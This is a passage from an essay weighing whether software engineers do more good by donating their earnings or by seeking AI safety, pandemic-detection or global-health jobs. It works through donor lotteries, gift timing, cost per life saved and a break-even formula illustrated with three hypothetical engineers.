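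Finally, small donors can help an organisation stay independent. If one foundation provides $1.5 million of a $2 million budget, its leaders will hesitate to publish something the foundation dislikes. Twelve engineers giving $40,000 each would provide another $480,000, enough to keep a few staff while the leaders looked for a new funder. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the nonprofit Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he expected midsize donors to play an outsize role. Where donors work also matters for groups that study AI companies. An engineer at a bank can give to METR without creating a conflict of interest, but a senior Anthropic employee may not be able to.

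### When the donor lacks time

Most engineers know little about which AI safety projects are good, and finding out takes time. Someone on median pay who spends 40 hours choosing where to give $13,600 uses about $2,600 worth of working time, equal to almost a fifth of the gift, and may still choose worse than a professional would.

One remedy is a pooled fund, in which experienced people choose grants on behalf of many donors. This makes sense for donors with no special knowledge, but it gives up most of the advantages of being a small donor. The fund's managers don't know the engineer's former colleague, and they are often short of time themselves. One forum user described the team at EA Funds, which runs several such funds, as "quite overworked".

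Donor lotteries solve the problem differently. Twenty people might each put in $20,000, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all $400,000 goes. Each donor has a 1 in 20 chance of directing the $400,000, so on average each still directs $20,000. But only the winner needs to do research, and with $400,000 at stake, 100 hours of it is worthwhile. If all 20 had spent 40 hours each, they would have used 800 hours and learned less. The winner can also pay one person's full cost for two years, which none of the 20 could have done alone. The other 19 have to accept that the winner may fund something they think is useless.

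An engineer can combine these approaches by keeping some money for unusual opportunities and putting the rest into a fund or a lottery. If no such opportunity comes up in a year, the whole amount can go to the fund.

### Giving before the Anthropic money arrives

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Kaufman argued for giving before Anthropic's money arrives. He usually gave half his income but was considering using savings to give more that December, because the charities he supported might soon be limited by capacity rather than money.

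Kaufman imagined having $200,000 to give to a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. He could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. Either way, the first $100,000 goes to this year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's funding or 1% to next year's. If each doubling of funding adds the same amount of progress, that money does almost nine times as much good now. Early money also lets an organisation hire and plan so that it can use later money well. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

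Kaufman's argument assumed that Anthropic would succeed, that its staff could sell their shares reasonably soon, and that they would want to fund the same charities as he did. One commenter put the chance that Anthropic would never list its shares at 50%. Another doubted that the staff would give much away, because surprisingly few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall. A third thought the tenfold increase in Kaufman's example was too large for the movement as a whole. Its funding was about $900 million a year, so donors would have to give $9 billion in 2026, or 3% of Anthropic's value at the time.

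The same commenter pointed out that big foundations can also anticipate the money. If they move their own spending forward, a small donor gains less by doing so. In Kaufman's example, if other donors responded by giving $5 million this year, the $100,000 would do only about twice as much good now as next year. Foundation spending has now moved forward in global health, where Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Its reasons were close to Kaufman's. It expected more donors later, and charities need time to grow.

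Anthropic's listing in November 2026 removed some of the doubts. It came months before June 2027, the median date on the prediction market Kaufman had quoted, and valued the company at about five times the $300 billion he had assumed. A $9 billion gift would now be 0.6% of Anthropic's value. It is still unclear what the staff will fund and how quickly. The head of Daffy, which manages charitable accounts for Anthropic's employees, told Pollard that the employees would give faster than earlier generations, but Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

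Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so a gift made in December 2026 can still arrive before theirs. The case for giving quickly is now strongest for an organisation that could use the money within a few months, for instance to hire someone before the larger donations come in. It is weak for projects that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to support, such as PauseAI, which may be just as short of money in 2028.

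Moving a gift forward can also save tax. An engineer on median pay who planned to give $13,600 in each of 2026 and 2027 could give the full $27,200 before the end of 2026. The combined gift is well above the standard deduction, and giving it in one year would save about $2,000.

### Global health as a comparison

Global health charities can spend extra money much more easily. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives the average cost of saving a life through four programmes that GiveWell funded in 2022–2024:

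| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $5,500 |

GiveWell (2026) estimated that the $427 million it directed in 2025 would save 86,000 lives, or about one for every $5,000. At that price, an engineer on median pay would save almost three lives a year by giving 10% of their pay and about eight by giving 30%. Ten years of giving 30% would save about 80 lives, not far from the 100 that 80,000 Hours mentions in its career guide.

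Saving a life through donations may become more expensive. GiveWell said in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it had lowered its threshold for funding a programme from eight times its benchmark to six. A programme that just meets the new threshold costs a third more for the same benefit than one that just met the old one. If the cost per life rose from $5,000 to $6,700, giving 30% would save six lives a year instead of eight. Coefficient has since promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledged that this would reduce the benefit of each further dollar.

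Even so, the shortage of money is plain. More than four million young children die each year in poorer countries, mostly from preventable causes. Governments are also cutting aid. The total fell by more than 20% in 2025, and Coefficient Giving (2026) cites a projection that health aid will be more than 25% below its 2024 level by 2030. GiveWell (2026) expects to grant over $1 billion in 2027 outside its malaria work and thinks it could grant more with more funding. Both organizations want more donors, so they have an interest in reporting a shortage, but the evidence of child deaths and aid cuts doesn't rely on their claims.

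What a donation can buy also depends on how much skilled labour the work needs. One recent grant of $62.6 million is paying for more than 16 million mosquito nets in Nigeria. In AI safety, the same sum would pay about 310 technical workers for a year, and they would need about 60 supervisors whom the field doesn't have. GiveWell has also needed more skilled staff, and its research team grew from 38 to 79 in two years. But each researcher can direct millions of dollars to programmes that can already deliver nets and vaccines.

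A donor may still do more good through AI safety than through global health. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion spent on global health saves 200,000 people. If an AI takeover would kill everyone alive, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save more people on average if it lowered the chance of a takeover by more than about 0.0024 percentage points. The LessWrong author who estimated the field's funding guessed that it would lower the chance by 0.15 points, about 60 times as much. A donor who thinks that guess is even roughly right should give to AI safety, but one who thinks it could easily be 100 times too high has good reason to buy mosquito nets, whose effects researchers have measured in many high-quality studies.

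## Using technical skill on other problems

Premise 5 also requires a job in AI safety to do more good than the same engineer's work on another problem. By May 2018, the forum post *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* had pointed out that people arguing over whether effective altruism lacked talent or money were often thinking of different causes. The table compares the post's rough estimates with the situation in 2026.

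| Cause | Missing people, 2018 | Missing money, 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | About 10 | About $86 million | Still short of money, even after Coefficient Giving's $1 billion |
| Animal welfare | Over 100 | Depends on whether one shares the main funder's priorities | Few nonprofit jobs for general applicants, though some specialist posts are hard to fill |
| AI | About 50 | Small | Short of senior people, with far more juniors than jobs |

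The author also guessed that organisations serving the whole movement needed about 20 people. Poverty charities mostly hired outside the movement, so they needed few of its members as staff, but closing their funding gap would have taken 1,720 people each donating half of a $100,000 salary. Commenters thought both poverty figures were too low. One noted that GiveWell's top charities alone could use about $400 million, and another that the world needed more than ten extra development economists. The estimates cover what a few favoured charities lacked, which is much less than solving the problems would take. Todd agreed that causes differ, but said that on his own ranking of them, people in the movement could generally still do more through direct work than by earning to give.

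A cause can also be short of people but have no use for a programmer, so an engineer needs to know what software each cause depends on.

### Detecting new pandemics

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Kaufman left Google to join, is now called SecureBio Detection. It sequences the genetic material in sewage and nasal swabs instead of testing for particular diseases, so it could in principle detect an unknown pathogen.

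A typical sewage sample produces about a billion pairs of short genetic sequences. Software compares these with known viruses and raises an alert if it finds a dangerous one. Another program looks for signs of genetic engineering, and an algorithm then pieces together the surrounding sequence so that staff can see where the sequence came from. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that this method once caught an engineered virus, which was a harmless product of vaccine development.

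Much of the difficulty comes from the amount of data. As it grew, part of the program that looks for genetic engineering slowed from seconds to hours, until the team rewrote it to finish in a few minutes. Alerts also threatened to overwhelm the human reviewers. AI models now handle the clear-cut ones, which has cut the reviewers' work by about 80%, according to SecureBio Detection (2026).

In October 2025, the system found measles virus in sewage that had been collected near Chicago 19 days earlier. CIDRAP's *Detection of a single measles infection using untargeted ultra-deep metagenomic sequencing* reports that the virus appeared to come from one sick child in an area of more than a million people. By March 2026 the system had detected measles 21 times, and its fastest warning had taken seven days. If an outbreak doubles every four days, a warning that comes 12 days sooner arrives when the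 outbreak is an eighth of the size. But the team doesn't yet know how many measles cases the system missed, and finding a known virus is easier than recognising a new one.

In June 2026, SecureBio Detection advertised two software jobs that required no knowledge of biology. Kaufman's *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers* (2026) lists salaries of $165,000 to $190,000 for speeding up the processing software and $195,000 to $220,000 for running its cloud computing. The team was handling more than 50 billion sequence pairs a week, expected to more than double that within a year, and wanted to cut processing time from about 12 hours to two. Saving ten hours shortens a seven-day process by only 6%, but ten hours is 14% of the three days the team eventually hopes to reach.

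People disagree about whether biosecurity as a whole is short of workers. In *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that about 160 people work full-time on the worst biological risks and that the main constraint is people. In *Is biosecurity oversaturated*, an engineering student reported that technical openings were scarce and often senior, and that every one the student saw on LinkedIn had at least 300 applicants per place. Both could be right, because the first writer mostly wanted people with experience of government, operations or supply chains. SecureBio Detection seems to want good engineers badly, since it offers $5,000 for a successful referral. But it was still raising money in March, and two vacancies aren't a large shortage.

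### Delivering cash and health care

GiveDirectly sends money straight to people living in poverty. According to its *Director of Engineering (Remote)*, it has delivered more than $1 billion to over two million people since 2011, and it expected $1 billion in revenue in 2026. Its engineers build the software that identifies recipients, catches fraud and sends payments through mobile-money services, often where internet connections are poor. GiveDirectly also wants to apply machine learning to phone records, satellite images and government registries, all of which contain errors.

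GiveDirectly has launched a new version of its payment platform, which it wants to expand until it can deliver $5 billion a year. In an advertisement on Impactpool, it said it was doubling its engineering team and looking for three managers, each to lead five to seven senior engineers. If it delivered $1 billion a year, an engineer who reduced losses to fees and fraud by 0.1% of that sum would get recipients another $1 million a year. However, payment companies employ many people with suitable experience, so GiveDirectly may well have a strong runner-up for each post. Its advertisements show that it is growing, but they don't prove that it struggles to hire.

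Dimagi, a for-profit social enterprise, makes software for community health workers. Its Connect platform notifies a worker about a home visit, verifies that the visit took place and releases the payment. The workers bring vitamin A, along with zinc and rehydration salts to treat diarrhoea. GiveWell recommended a grant of about $1 million in 2024 to test Connect in Nigeria, and a larger pilot in 2025 supported 400,000 visits to children.

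Dimagi (2026) says that Connect has recorded more than 1.5 million verified visits, but that doesn't show how many lives the visits saved. DIV Fund's *Testing a Digital Platform and Incentives to Deliver Child Health Care* describes a randomised trial that will compare Connect's cost-effectiveness with that of existing methods. The verification also needs testing. GiveWell paid for an independent audit of 360 households in 24 villages, but warned in *Innovations for Poverty Action — Audit of Dimagi CommCare Connect Pilot* (2025) that this might be too few to validate the system fully. Nothing suggests that Dimagi is short of engineers. Since the cuts to American aid, its chief executive has been more concerned with what health programmes can afford.

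### Helping farmed animals

Fish Welfare Initiative sends staff to fish farms in India to measure water quality and advise farmers when conditions are bad for the fish. The staff rely on a database and dashboard to monitor each farm. In a randomised trial with 53 farms, Fish Welfare Initiative found that the programme seemed to improve water quality substantially. The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much the software contributed.

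Visiting farms takes time, which limits how many the charity can help, so it offered a prize for a way to judge water quality from satellite data. Ten entrants submitted 33 models, and none met the minimum requirements. The charity tried again in 2025, when it offered a prize of up to $100,000 and gave entrants measurements from more than 200 farms, according to India Water Portal's *Applications Invited for Innovation Challenge Version 2* (2025). A specialist in satellite imagery might do a lot of good here, but most software engineers would need to learn a new field first.

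The dashboard needed much less work. In its February 2026 advertisement *Database Software Advisor*, Fish Welfare Initiative asked for an experienced volunteer for three to six hours a month, partly to help staff use AI coding tools well. An engineer could do this alongside a full-time job, including one chosen for earning to give.

The main shortage at animal charities has shifted from money to people, and partly back again. In 2015 Todd described vegan charities as short of money. By September 2017 Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farmed animals, thought they were shorter of talent than of money, mainly because Open Philanthropy had begun funding the field. A commenter on the 2018 estimates suspected that this "talent gap" came largely from low pay.

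Lauren Mee founded an organisation to recruit for farmed-animal charities, but now thinks they may have nearly all the people they can use (*Why I No Longer Believe the Nonprofit Sector Is the Best Place*). Mee estimates that there may be fewer than 20 charity jobs a year worldwide in which one more talented person makes a large difference, and suggests looking at food companies, retailers and government instead. One reply named exceptions, including fundraising, management and lobbying. An earlier survey of charities, *Effective animal advocacy bottlenecks surveys*, found that the hardest posts to fill were also outside software, in leadership, fundraising and policy.

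### Government services

Government engineers can reach far more people than most charities, but they have little control over whether their work survives a change of leadership.

Low pay and slow hiring make some of these posts hard to fill, as the UK's AI Security Institute found before it got permission to recruit faster. An engineer who accepts a government salary may therefore be harder to replace than one who joins a popular nonprofit. But the institute was trying to hire AI specialists, so its experience is weaker evidence of a shortage of ordinary programmers.

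### Importance, need and fit

To compare one of these jobs with AI safety, an engineer has to make three separate judgements. *Importance* is how much good a given amount of progress on the problem would do, including how urgent that progress is. *Need* is how much progress one more typical engineer would add, after allowing for whoever would otherwise do the work. *Fit* is how productive this engineer would be compared with a typical one. Multiplying the three gives a rough score.

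Suppose an engineer has spent ten years building large data systems and has little interest in AI research. The numbers are invented.

| | AI safety | Pandemic detection |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5 | 1 |
| Need | 1 | 3 |
| Fit | 0.8 | 2 |
| Score | 4 | 6 |

Pandemic detection wins even though AI safety is five times as important, but only because the engineer is both a better fit for the job and more needed there. If the engineer fitted both jobs equally well, AI safety would win by 5 to 3, and if the need were equal, it would win by 4 to 2. AI safety would also win if it were more than 7.5 times as important.

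A threefold difference in need is plausible. If each doubling of a field's workers adds the same amount of progress, one more person adds 8 to 19 times as much in a field of 160 people as in one of 1,300 to 3,100. But the 160 excludes the many public health workers who also fight outbreaks, and an engineer can benefit from the difference only if one of the few software jobs is open.

Fit matters even more when there is a strong runner-up for the job. If the runner-up is 1.5 times as productive as a typical engineer, hiring someone who is 2 times as productive as a typical engineer adds 0.5 of a typical engineer's work, while hiring someone who is 1.6 times as productive adds only 0.1. Being 20% less productive reduces the contribution by 80%. A commenter on the 2018 estimates therefore warned against choosing the most pressing problem first and only then looking for a way to help. Some people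 can do more about a less pressing problem because they are unusually good at that work.

### Can importance outweigh fit?

Problems may differ in importance much more than jobs differ in how well they suit one person. For this reason, tlevin (2022) argued in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* that people should start with the most important work and rule it out only on good evidence that it doesn't suit them. If technical safety research is more than ten times as valuable as policy or philosophy work, adding 0.01% to the research does more good than adding 0.1% to the other work. tlevin thought many people gave up too early because they compared themselves with the experts they met, some of whom just knew vocabulary that a newcomer could learn in a couple of weeks.

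This reply is strong for anyone who believes the largest estimates of AI risk. The LessWrong author guesses that a dollar does about 60 times as much good in AI safety as in global health. If the same ratio held for labour, an engineer would have to be an extraordinarily better fit for GiveDirectly, or extraordinarily more needed there, to justify joining it. The reply is a weaker argument against working on pandemic detection, which could also prevent a catastrophe. Kaufman argues that as AI becomes a better substitute for expert biologists, engineering a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone notices gets easier. Someone worried about AI therefore has an extra reason to work on detection.

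Judgements of importance can also change quickly. In May 2023, less than a year after publishing the argument, tlevin no longer endorsed its conclusion and thought most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance. tlevin still stood by much of the reasoning, but policy work now seemed more tractable and technical research less so. Fit is easier to check than importance. No trial can show that one problem is ten times as important as another, but an employer can learn something about a person's fit from a few days' trial.

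Testing fit also takes time. In reply to tlevin, Todd estimated that a year's delay reduces a career's impact by about 6.6%, so a year of exploring is worthwhile if it leads to a path about 7% better. He assumed a 5% chance each year that AI would make all later work pointless. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast implies a much higher chance, so a few weeks of applications and work trials make more sense than a year of exploring.

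An engineer who thinks AI safety is ten times as important as anything else should apply for AI safety jobs first. But if no employer makes an offer, the field's importance doesn't make the engineer's own work more valuable, and a good job at SecureBio Detection or GiveDirectly is better than years of further applications. Someone who thinks AI safety is only two or three times as important should apply for both kinds of job from the start.

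## Comparing the options for three engineers

An engineer who tries to get an AI safety job and fails can usually go back to a technology job and donate. So before trying, they need to know whether an attempt is likely enough to succeed to be worth making, not which career would do more good.

### When trying is worthwhile

The answer depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the attempt leads to a job.
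- T is the number of years the engineer would stay in that job.
- R, the indifference value, is the yearly donation the employer would accept in the engineer's place.
- d is the extra amount the engineer would donate each year by working in technology instead.
- c is the cost of trying, measured in donations the engineer gives up while preparing and applying.

If the attempt fails, the engineer goes back to donating d a year and has lost only c. If it succeeds, the employer gets work worth R a year but the engineer stops donating d, so the job does R − d more good each year for T years. On average, trying is worthwhile when

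p × T × (R − d) > c

For an engineer who would donate $50,000 a year, needs six months without pay to prepare, and would then stay in the job for three years, c is $25,000. If R is $200,000, getting the job is worth 3 × $150,000 = $450,000, and the engineer should try if the chance of success is above 5.6%. If R is $60,000, getting the job is worth $30,000, and the chance has to be above 83%. If R is below $50,000, the engineer should keep donating even if an employer offers the job immediately.

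These figures are only illustrations, and R is the hardest to estimate. The averages that Moss and Sleegers collected work out at about $30,000 a year for a junior post and $152,000 for a senior one, but the answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Another survey suggests a similar value for junior people. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* covers 50 blog readers with experience in AI alignment. The median respondent thought that one extra researcher graduating from a programme like MATS was worth the same as giving a good grantmaker $125,000. That sum covers the researcher's whole career, so it comes to at most about $42,000 a year if the career lasts at least three years. The survey's author recommends treating the results only as a very rough starting point.

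### If donations do more good elsewhere

The rule so far assumes that the engineer would donate to the same employer. Let k be the good a dollar does in the best place the engineer could give it, compared with a dollar given to the employer. The rule then becomes

p × T × (R − k × d) > k × c

The table shows what this does to the same engineer, who would donate $50,000 a year.

| Value of a donated dollar (k) | Chance needed if R is $200,000 | Chance needed if R is $60,000 |
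|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 12% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 83% |
| 2 | 17% | No chance is high enough |

A well-informed donor may be able to get k above 1. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) advises donors to look for good work that other people don't know about. Other donors have probably already funded the obviously excellent projects, so a well-known project that still needs money may be one they rejected.

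One commenter on the grantmaking survey noted that $100,000, the author's rounded value for a researcher, was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort. If so, donors who paid for extra places would get a k of about 4, and a job with an R of $200,000 would be no better than donating $50,000. Another commenter objected that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the average graduate. Many participants have also already learned a lot from other programmes, which cost money too. The objection is stronger now that fellowships train more people than the field has been hiring.

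But k may be below 1 for a gift to a large foundation that already has more money than its staff can spend carefully.

For a rich employer, by contrast, k may be well above 1. If an extra dollar there does half as much good as a dollar donated elsewhere, an R of $400,000 is worth only $200,000 in donations elsewhere.

### Three engineers

The next table applies the rule to three invented people, with k set at 1. The first is a new graduate who would give 10% of a $100,000 salary. The second is a mid-career engineer who has built large systems and would give 30% of $190,000. The third is a senior security engineer or engineering manager who would give 30% of $350,000. The first two would take six months off to prepare, and the third would take three. Each cell shows a plausible range, followed by the value used in the calculation.

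| | New graduate | Mid-career engineer | Senior security engineer or manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting a job (p) | 3–20% (10%) | 10–40% (25%) | 20–60% (40%) |
| Years in the job (T) | 1–4 (3) | 1–5 (3) | 1–5 (3) |
| Indifference value (R) | $0–60,000 ($30,000) | $30,000–200,000 ($120,000) | $100,000–480,000 ($250,000) |
| Yearly donation (d) | $5,000–20,000 ($10,000) | $19,000–105,000 ($57,000) | $35,000–175,000 ($105,000) |
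| Cost of trying (c) | $2,500–10,000 ($5,000) | $9,500–52,500 ($28,500) | $8,750–43,750 ($26,250) |
| Chance needed | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| Average gain from trying | $1,000 | $19,000 | $148,000 |
| Lowest R that justifies trying | $27,000 | $95,000 | $127,000 |

Nobody has measured p for people like these, so its values here are guesses based on how many people apply to fellowships and how few junior jobs there are. The values of R are hardly more reliable. The highest, $480,000, is roughly what employers in the 2024 survey would have wanted as yearly compensation for leaving a senior post empty.

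For the new graduate, a full-time attempt is only just worthwhile. If R falls from $30,000 to $27,000, which could happen if the runner-up is a little better than usual, it no longer is. The attempt also costs the graduate half a year's salary, most of which c leaves out because the graduate would have spent or saved it. More education doesn't necessarily make a safety job easier to get. *job diary* (2026) is by someone about to finish a doctorate who found it "super challenging" to get a job in alignment and had learned from training language models how much engineering skill matters in safety research. The graduate should normally look for a good software job and apply for safety jobs at the same time.

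The mid-career engineer has a better case, but its strength depends heavily on how much they would donate. If they would give more than about $72,000 a year, taking six months off is no longer worth it at these odds. Someone in the same position who earns $350,000 and gives half should turn down the safety job unless R is above $175,000. But many engineers give far less than they could. If the mid-career engineer would donate only $10,000 a year, the chance of success needed to justify the six months off falls from 15% to below 2%.

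The senior engineer or manager should almost certainly try. Taking three months off would be a mistake only if R fell by about half, from $250,000 to $127,000. That could happen if employers had other strong candidates, which is more likely for some posts than others. METR's *Security Engineer* advertisement lists familiarity with AI security research only among the "nice to haves". This makes the job easier to move into, but it also lets METR hire experienced security engineers from any industry, so the runner-up may be very good. A manager who knows AI safety well might be harder to replace.

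Short AI timelines change the results most for the graduate and the mid-career engineer. If the job would last only one year, the chance needed triples, to 25% for the graduate, 45% for the mid-career engineer and 18% for the senior one. Only the senior engineer should then take time off to prepare. Work done in that year might be worth far more than usual, but the same could be true of donations.

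All three can keep most of their donations by applying while they are still employed. If each gives up only two weeks' donations, a chance of success of about 1% is enough to justify applying. In *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler*, Jen makes a similar suggestion to people who have just lost technology jobs. These people are already applying for work, so adding a few applications to AI safety organisations takes little extra effort.

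### What happened to people who tried

Jay Bailey had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, including a year and a half at Amazon, but had almost no experience in machine learning. According to *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*, a grant paid for the retraining, and Bailey then got into MATS. But *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes much of the following year as "flailing around". Bailey spent time at MATS trying to get better at mathematics instead of using engineering skills, then applied for a second place and gave up during the trial project.

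Things improved when Bailey stopped trying to lead research and took over engineering tasks for a collaborator, Joseph Bloom. To explain why, Bailey supposed that Bloom was five times more productive than Bailey at research but only twice as productive at engineering. An hour of Bailey's engineering would then save Bloom half an hour, in which Bloom could do as much research as Bailey could in two and a half hours. At the end of 2023 Bailey applied for jobs testing AI models, got far in the hiring process at Apollo Research, and was then hired by the UK government's AI task force, which later became the AI Security Institute.

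A software developer in Canada moved in the other direction, from engineering towards policy, and didn't get a job. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* explains that the developer had noticed machine-learning researchers and officials talking past each other, and took a master's degree to help them communicate. The degree led to a government internship and regular contact with a senior official. The developer then applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, and to every company affiliated with the International AI Safety Report that was hiring. People who seemed likely to know kept saying the developer sounded "super-qualified", but none of the applications led to an interview.

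The whole attempt took about three years. If the mid-career engineer in the table did the same, they would give up $171,000 in donations and need a 90% chance of success. The Canadian developer may have lost much less, because they were "extremely burnt out" from programming before the attempt. Someone who can't bear another three years in software shouldn't calculate d as if they could.

Jen's examples are more encouraging. One engineer left Amazon, joined an incubator run by BlueDot and then got a technical job at Andon Labs. Another went from Google to a research fellowship alongside Redwood Research. But Jen chose these examples to inspire others, and Coefficient Giving pays Jen to organise an effective altruism group, so an engineer can't estimate their own chances from them. One reader replied that their own AI safety organisation had just turned down applicants with exceptional talent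 and persistence.

Kaufman had much more to give up. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) reports that his household's yearly donations fell from about $440,000 in the 2022 accounts, adjusted for inflation, to $142,000 in the latest ones. By this rule, the move is worthwhile only if his work on detecting pandemics does at least as much good as roughly $300,000 a year in donations. That figure understates the donations lost, because about half of his current giving comes from savings that he expects to have used up by 2028. Kaufman thinks the move was "well worth it", because he sees many projects that mainly need dedicated people to create them.

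Some engineers are probably right to keep donating. In *dan.pandori's Quick takes* (2024), a thread that continues into 2026, dan.pandori describes living on about $45,000 a year, or 5% of gross income, which implies an income of around $900,000. Giving 30% of that would come to $270,000 a year, more than the R assumed for the senior engineer in the table. In May 2026 dan.pandori gave more than in any earlier year. This was over 40% of the engineer's lifetime donations, and about 80% of it went to AI safety. Half of the AI safety money went to the kind of nonprofit that US law allows to do more political work, which many foundations find hard to fund.

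### Testing fit before leaving a job

A short test can be valuable even if it is often wrong. Suppose the mid-career engineer can try a small project that would go well for 80% of people who would eventually get a job and 40% of people who would not. The engineer's initial chance of getting a job is 25%. Doing well raises it to 40%, and doing badly lowers it to 10%, which is below the 15% needed to justify six months off. Using the result to decide whether to continue raises the average gain by almost $5,000, which is about a month of this engineer's donations and much more than a weekend project costs.

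The best projects resemble the job. An engineer who wants to test AI models could build a small test, run it on several models and publish the code and results. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web developer, doubted the repeated advice to write publicly about AI safety. Ben West, who hires generalists, shared those doubts and suggested that applicants "clearly demonstrate success" in whatever they want to be hired for, which for a software engineer usually means showing working software.

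A part-time BlueDot course takes a few hours a week and mainly shows whether someone is interested enough in the subject to keep going. Intensive courses give a better idea of what the technical work is like. In *deco's quick takes*, deco was a Swift developer who spent two months on ARBOx and ARENA, two practical courses in machine learning for AI safety. ARBOx took three weeks, including one of preparation, and involved a lot of pair programming. An engineer who finds in those three weeks that they dislike this kind of work can avoid a much longer retraining.

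A fellowship tests fit best because a mentor sees the engineer's work for months, but it usually means leaving a job. So it makes sense to apply early and accept a place only after doing some of the less demanding tests. Bailey's experience is also a warning against treating admission as the goal. Bailey applied to a wide range of mentors to get into MATS, but then was not very excited about the research.

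Employers can answer some questions better than a test can. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Todd suggests asking people at an organisation how the engineer's skills might help, and what the engineer should do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. If two employers name the same missing skill, the engineer has a good reason to learn it. If nobody can think of a suitable role, the engineer should try a different kind of organisation before spending months on preparation.

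An engineer with an offer can ask the employer about R directly. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the survey by Moss and Sleegers, pointed out that people considering earning to give can ask recruiters the survey's question instead of relying on averages. The mid-career engineer might ask, "Would you rather have me for three years, or your second choice and $57,000 a year?" The employer can answer without calculating anything, but it may exaggerate its preference for the engineer out of politeness or to get them to accept, so a hesitant answer is more informative than an enthusiastic one. An employer with more good candidates than money, like Forethought in 2025, could well prefer the donation.

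### When to stop

Engineers can stop an attempt more easily if they decided beforehand what would count as failure. Bailey's plan was to leave the field after failing to get a job and being refused funding twice. Others might set a deadline or a limit on how much of their savings to spend.

Early rejections matter more when there are many of them. Suppose a suitable engineer has a 20% chance of an interview from each application, and an unsuitable one has a 2% chance. An engineer who starts with a 50% chance of being suitable and gets no interviews from 15 applications now has less than a 5% chance of being suitable. But the application may be the problem, so it is worth asking someone in the field to read it before giving up. Reaching several final rounds is a good reason to continue, even if none leads to an offer.

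If the mid-career engineer has no job after six months, the decision to continue should not depend on costs already paid. Another six months will cost a further $28,500 in donations and will again need a 15% chance of success to be worthwhile. The chance will probably have fallen, because the most suitable employers will already have said no. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is by a developer who spent four years on what seemed the right thing to do, was "ultimately unsuccessful", and decided to return to software, which was more fun.

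Stopping doesn't have to be permanent. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes someone who became interested in AI safety in 2018 but doubted they were suited to it, then decided in 2022 to leave software development for the field. Someone who goes back to industry can keep learning and try again if they gain a skill that employers need.

### Costs the formula leaves out

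The rule counts only lost donations as the cost of trying, but the engineer also needs money to live on. Someone who spends $60,000 a year needs $30,000 for six months off, and more if the search takes longer. Marais spent six months treating paid work as a side project while redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations without pay. By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no contract. Marais had also heard "whispers of exploitation", and people who feel they must work for free to get a job are easy to exploit. One reader suggested that organisations offer short paid contracts instead, which would let both sides test the fit.

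Another reader, Karen Maria Alston, wondered whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of Alston's mentors was leaving because of family obligations and the need for income. Kaufman's household spends more than $42,000 a year on childcare, but it could pay off its house and still have about $1 million in savings. A parent without such savings would risk much more by making the same move.

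Some engineers can't take six months off. If their work visa depends on their employer, resigning may mean leaving the country. Some government jobs are open only to citizens. People who live far from the main AI safety organisations may have to move, as Bailey did, giving up an apartment in Australia to work in London. The Canadian developer wanted to work on policy but found few openings in Canada, and a forecast of public spending cuts might have been reason enough to look abroad from the start.

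Going back to technology may be harder than the rule assumes, especially as AI makes some employers reluctant to hire. If the mid-career engineer needs three extra months to find a technology job after failing, the average gain from trying falls from about $19,000 to $8,000. If the only job they could get also paid much less, the attempt would probably not be worth it. On the podcast SuperDataScience, Todd recommends having a plan A, some nearby alternatives as plan B, and a plan Z in case everything goes wrong. An engineer's plan Z might be a former employer who would take them back.

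Older applicants may have more to lose, but they can also find roles without depending on job boards. *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* is by someone who wrote in March 2025 about pursuing a late-career move and became operations director of MATS that June. The writer credits building new relationships and repeatedly testing where existing strengths would be useful, and says the change did not start with a job board.

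After a year of rejections without an interview, the Canadian developer no longer had the energy to continue, even if continuing was a good idea. The attempt still brought some benefits. The developer had felt only adequate as a programmer and was glad to be good at something again.

Donating can also be hard on morale. dan.pandori calls earning to give "lonely", because colleagues rarely share the donor's values and the donor has to keep deciding to give the money away. Other donors suggested automatic payments, and one mentioned a regular meetup in London. Without such support, an engineer may gradually give less, so someone who knows they would struggle to keep donating alone should use a lower d when deciding whether to try for a safety job.
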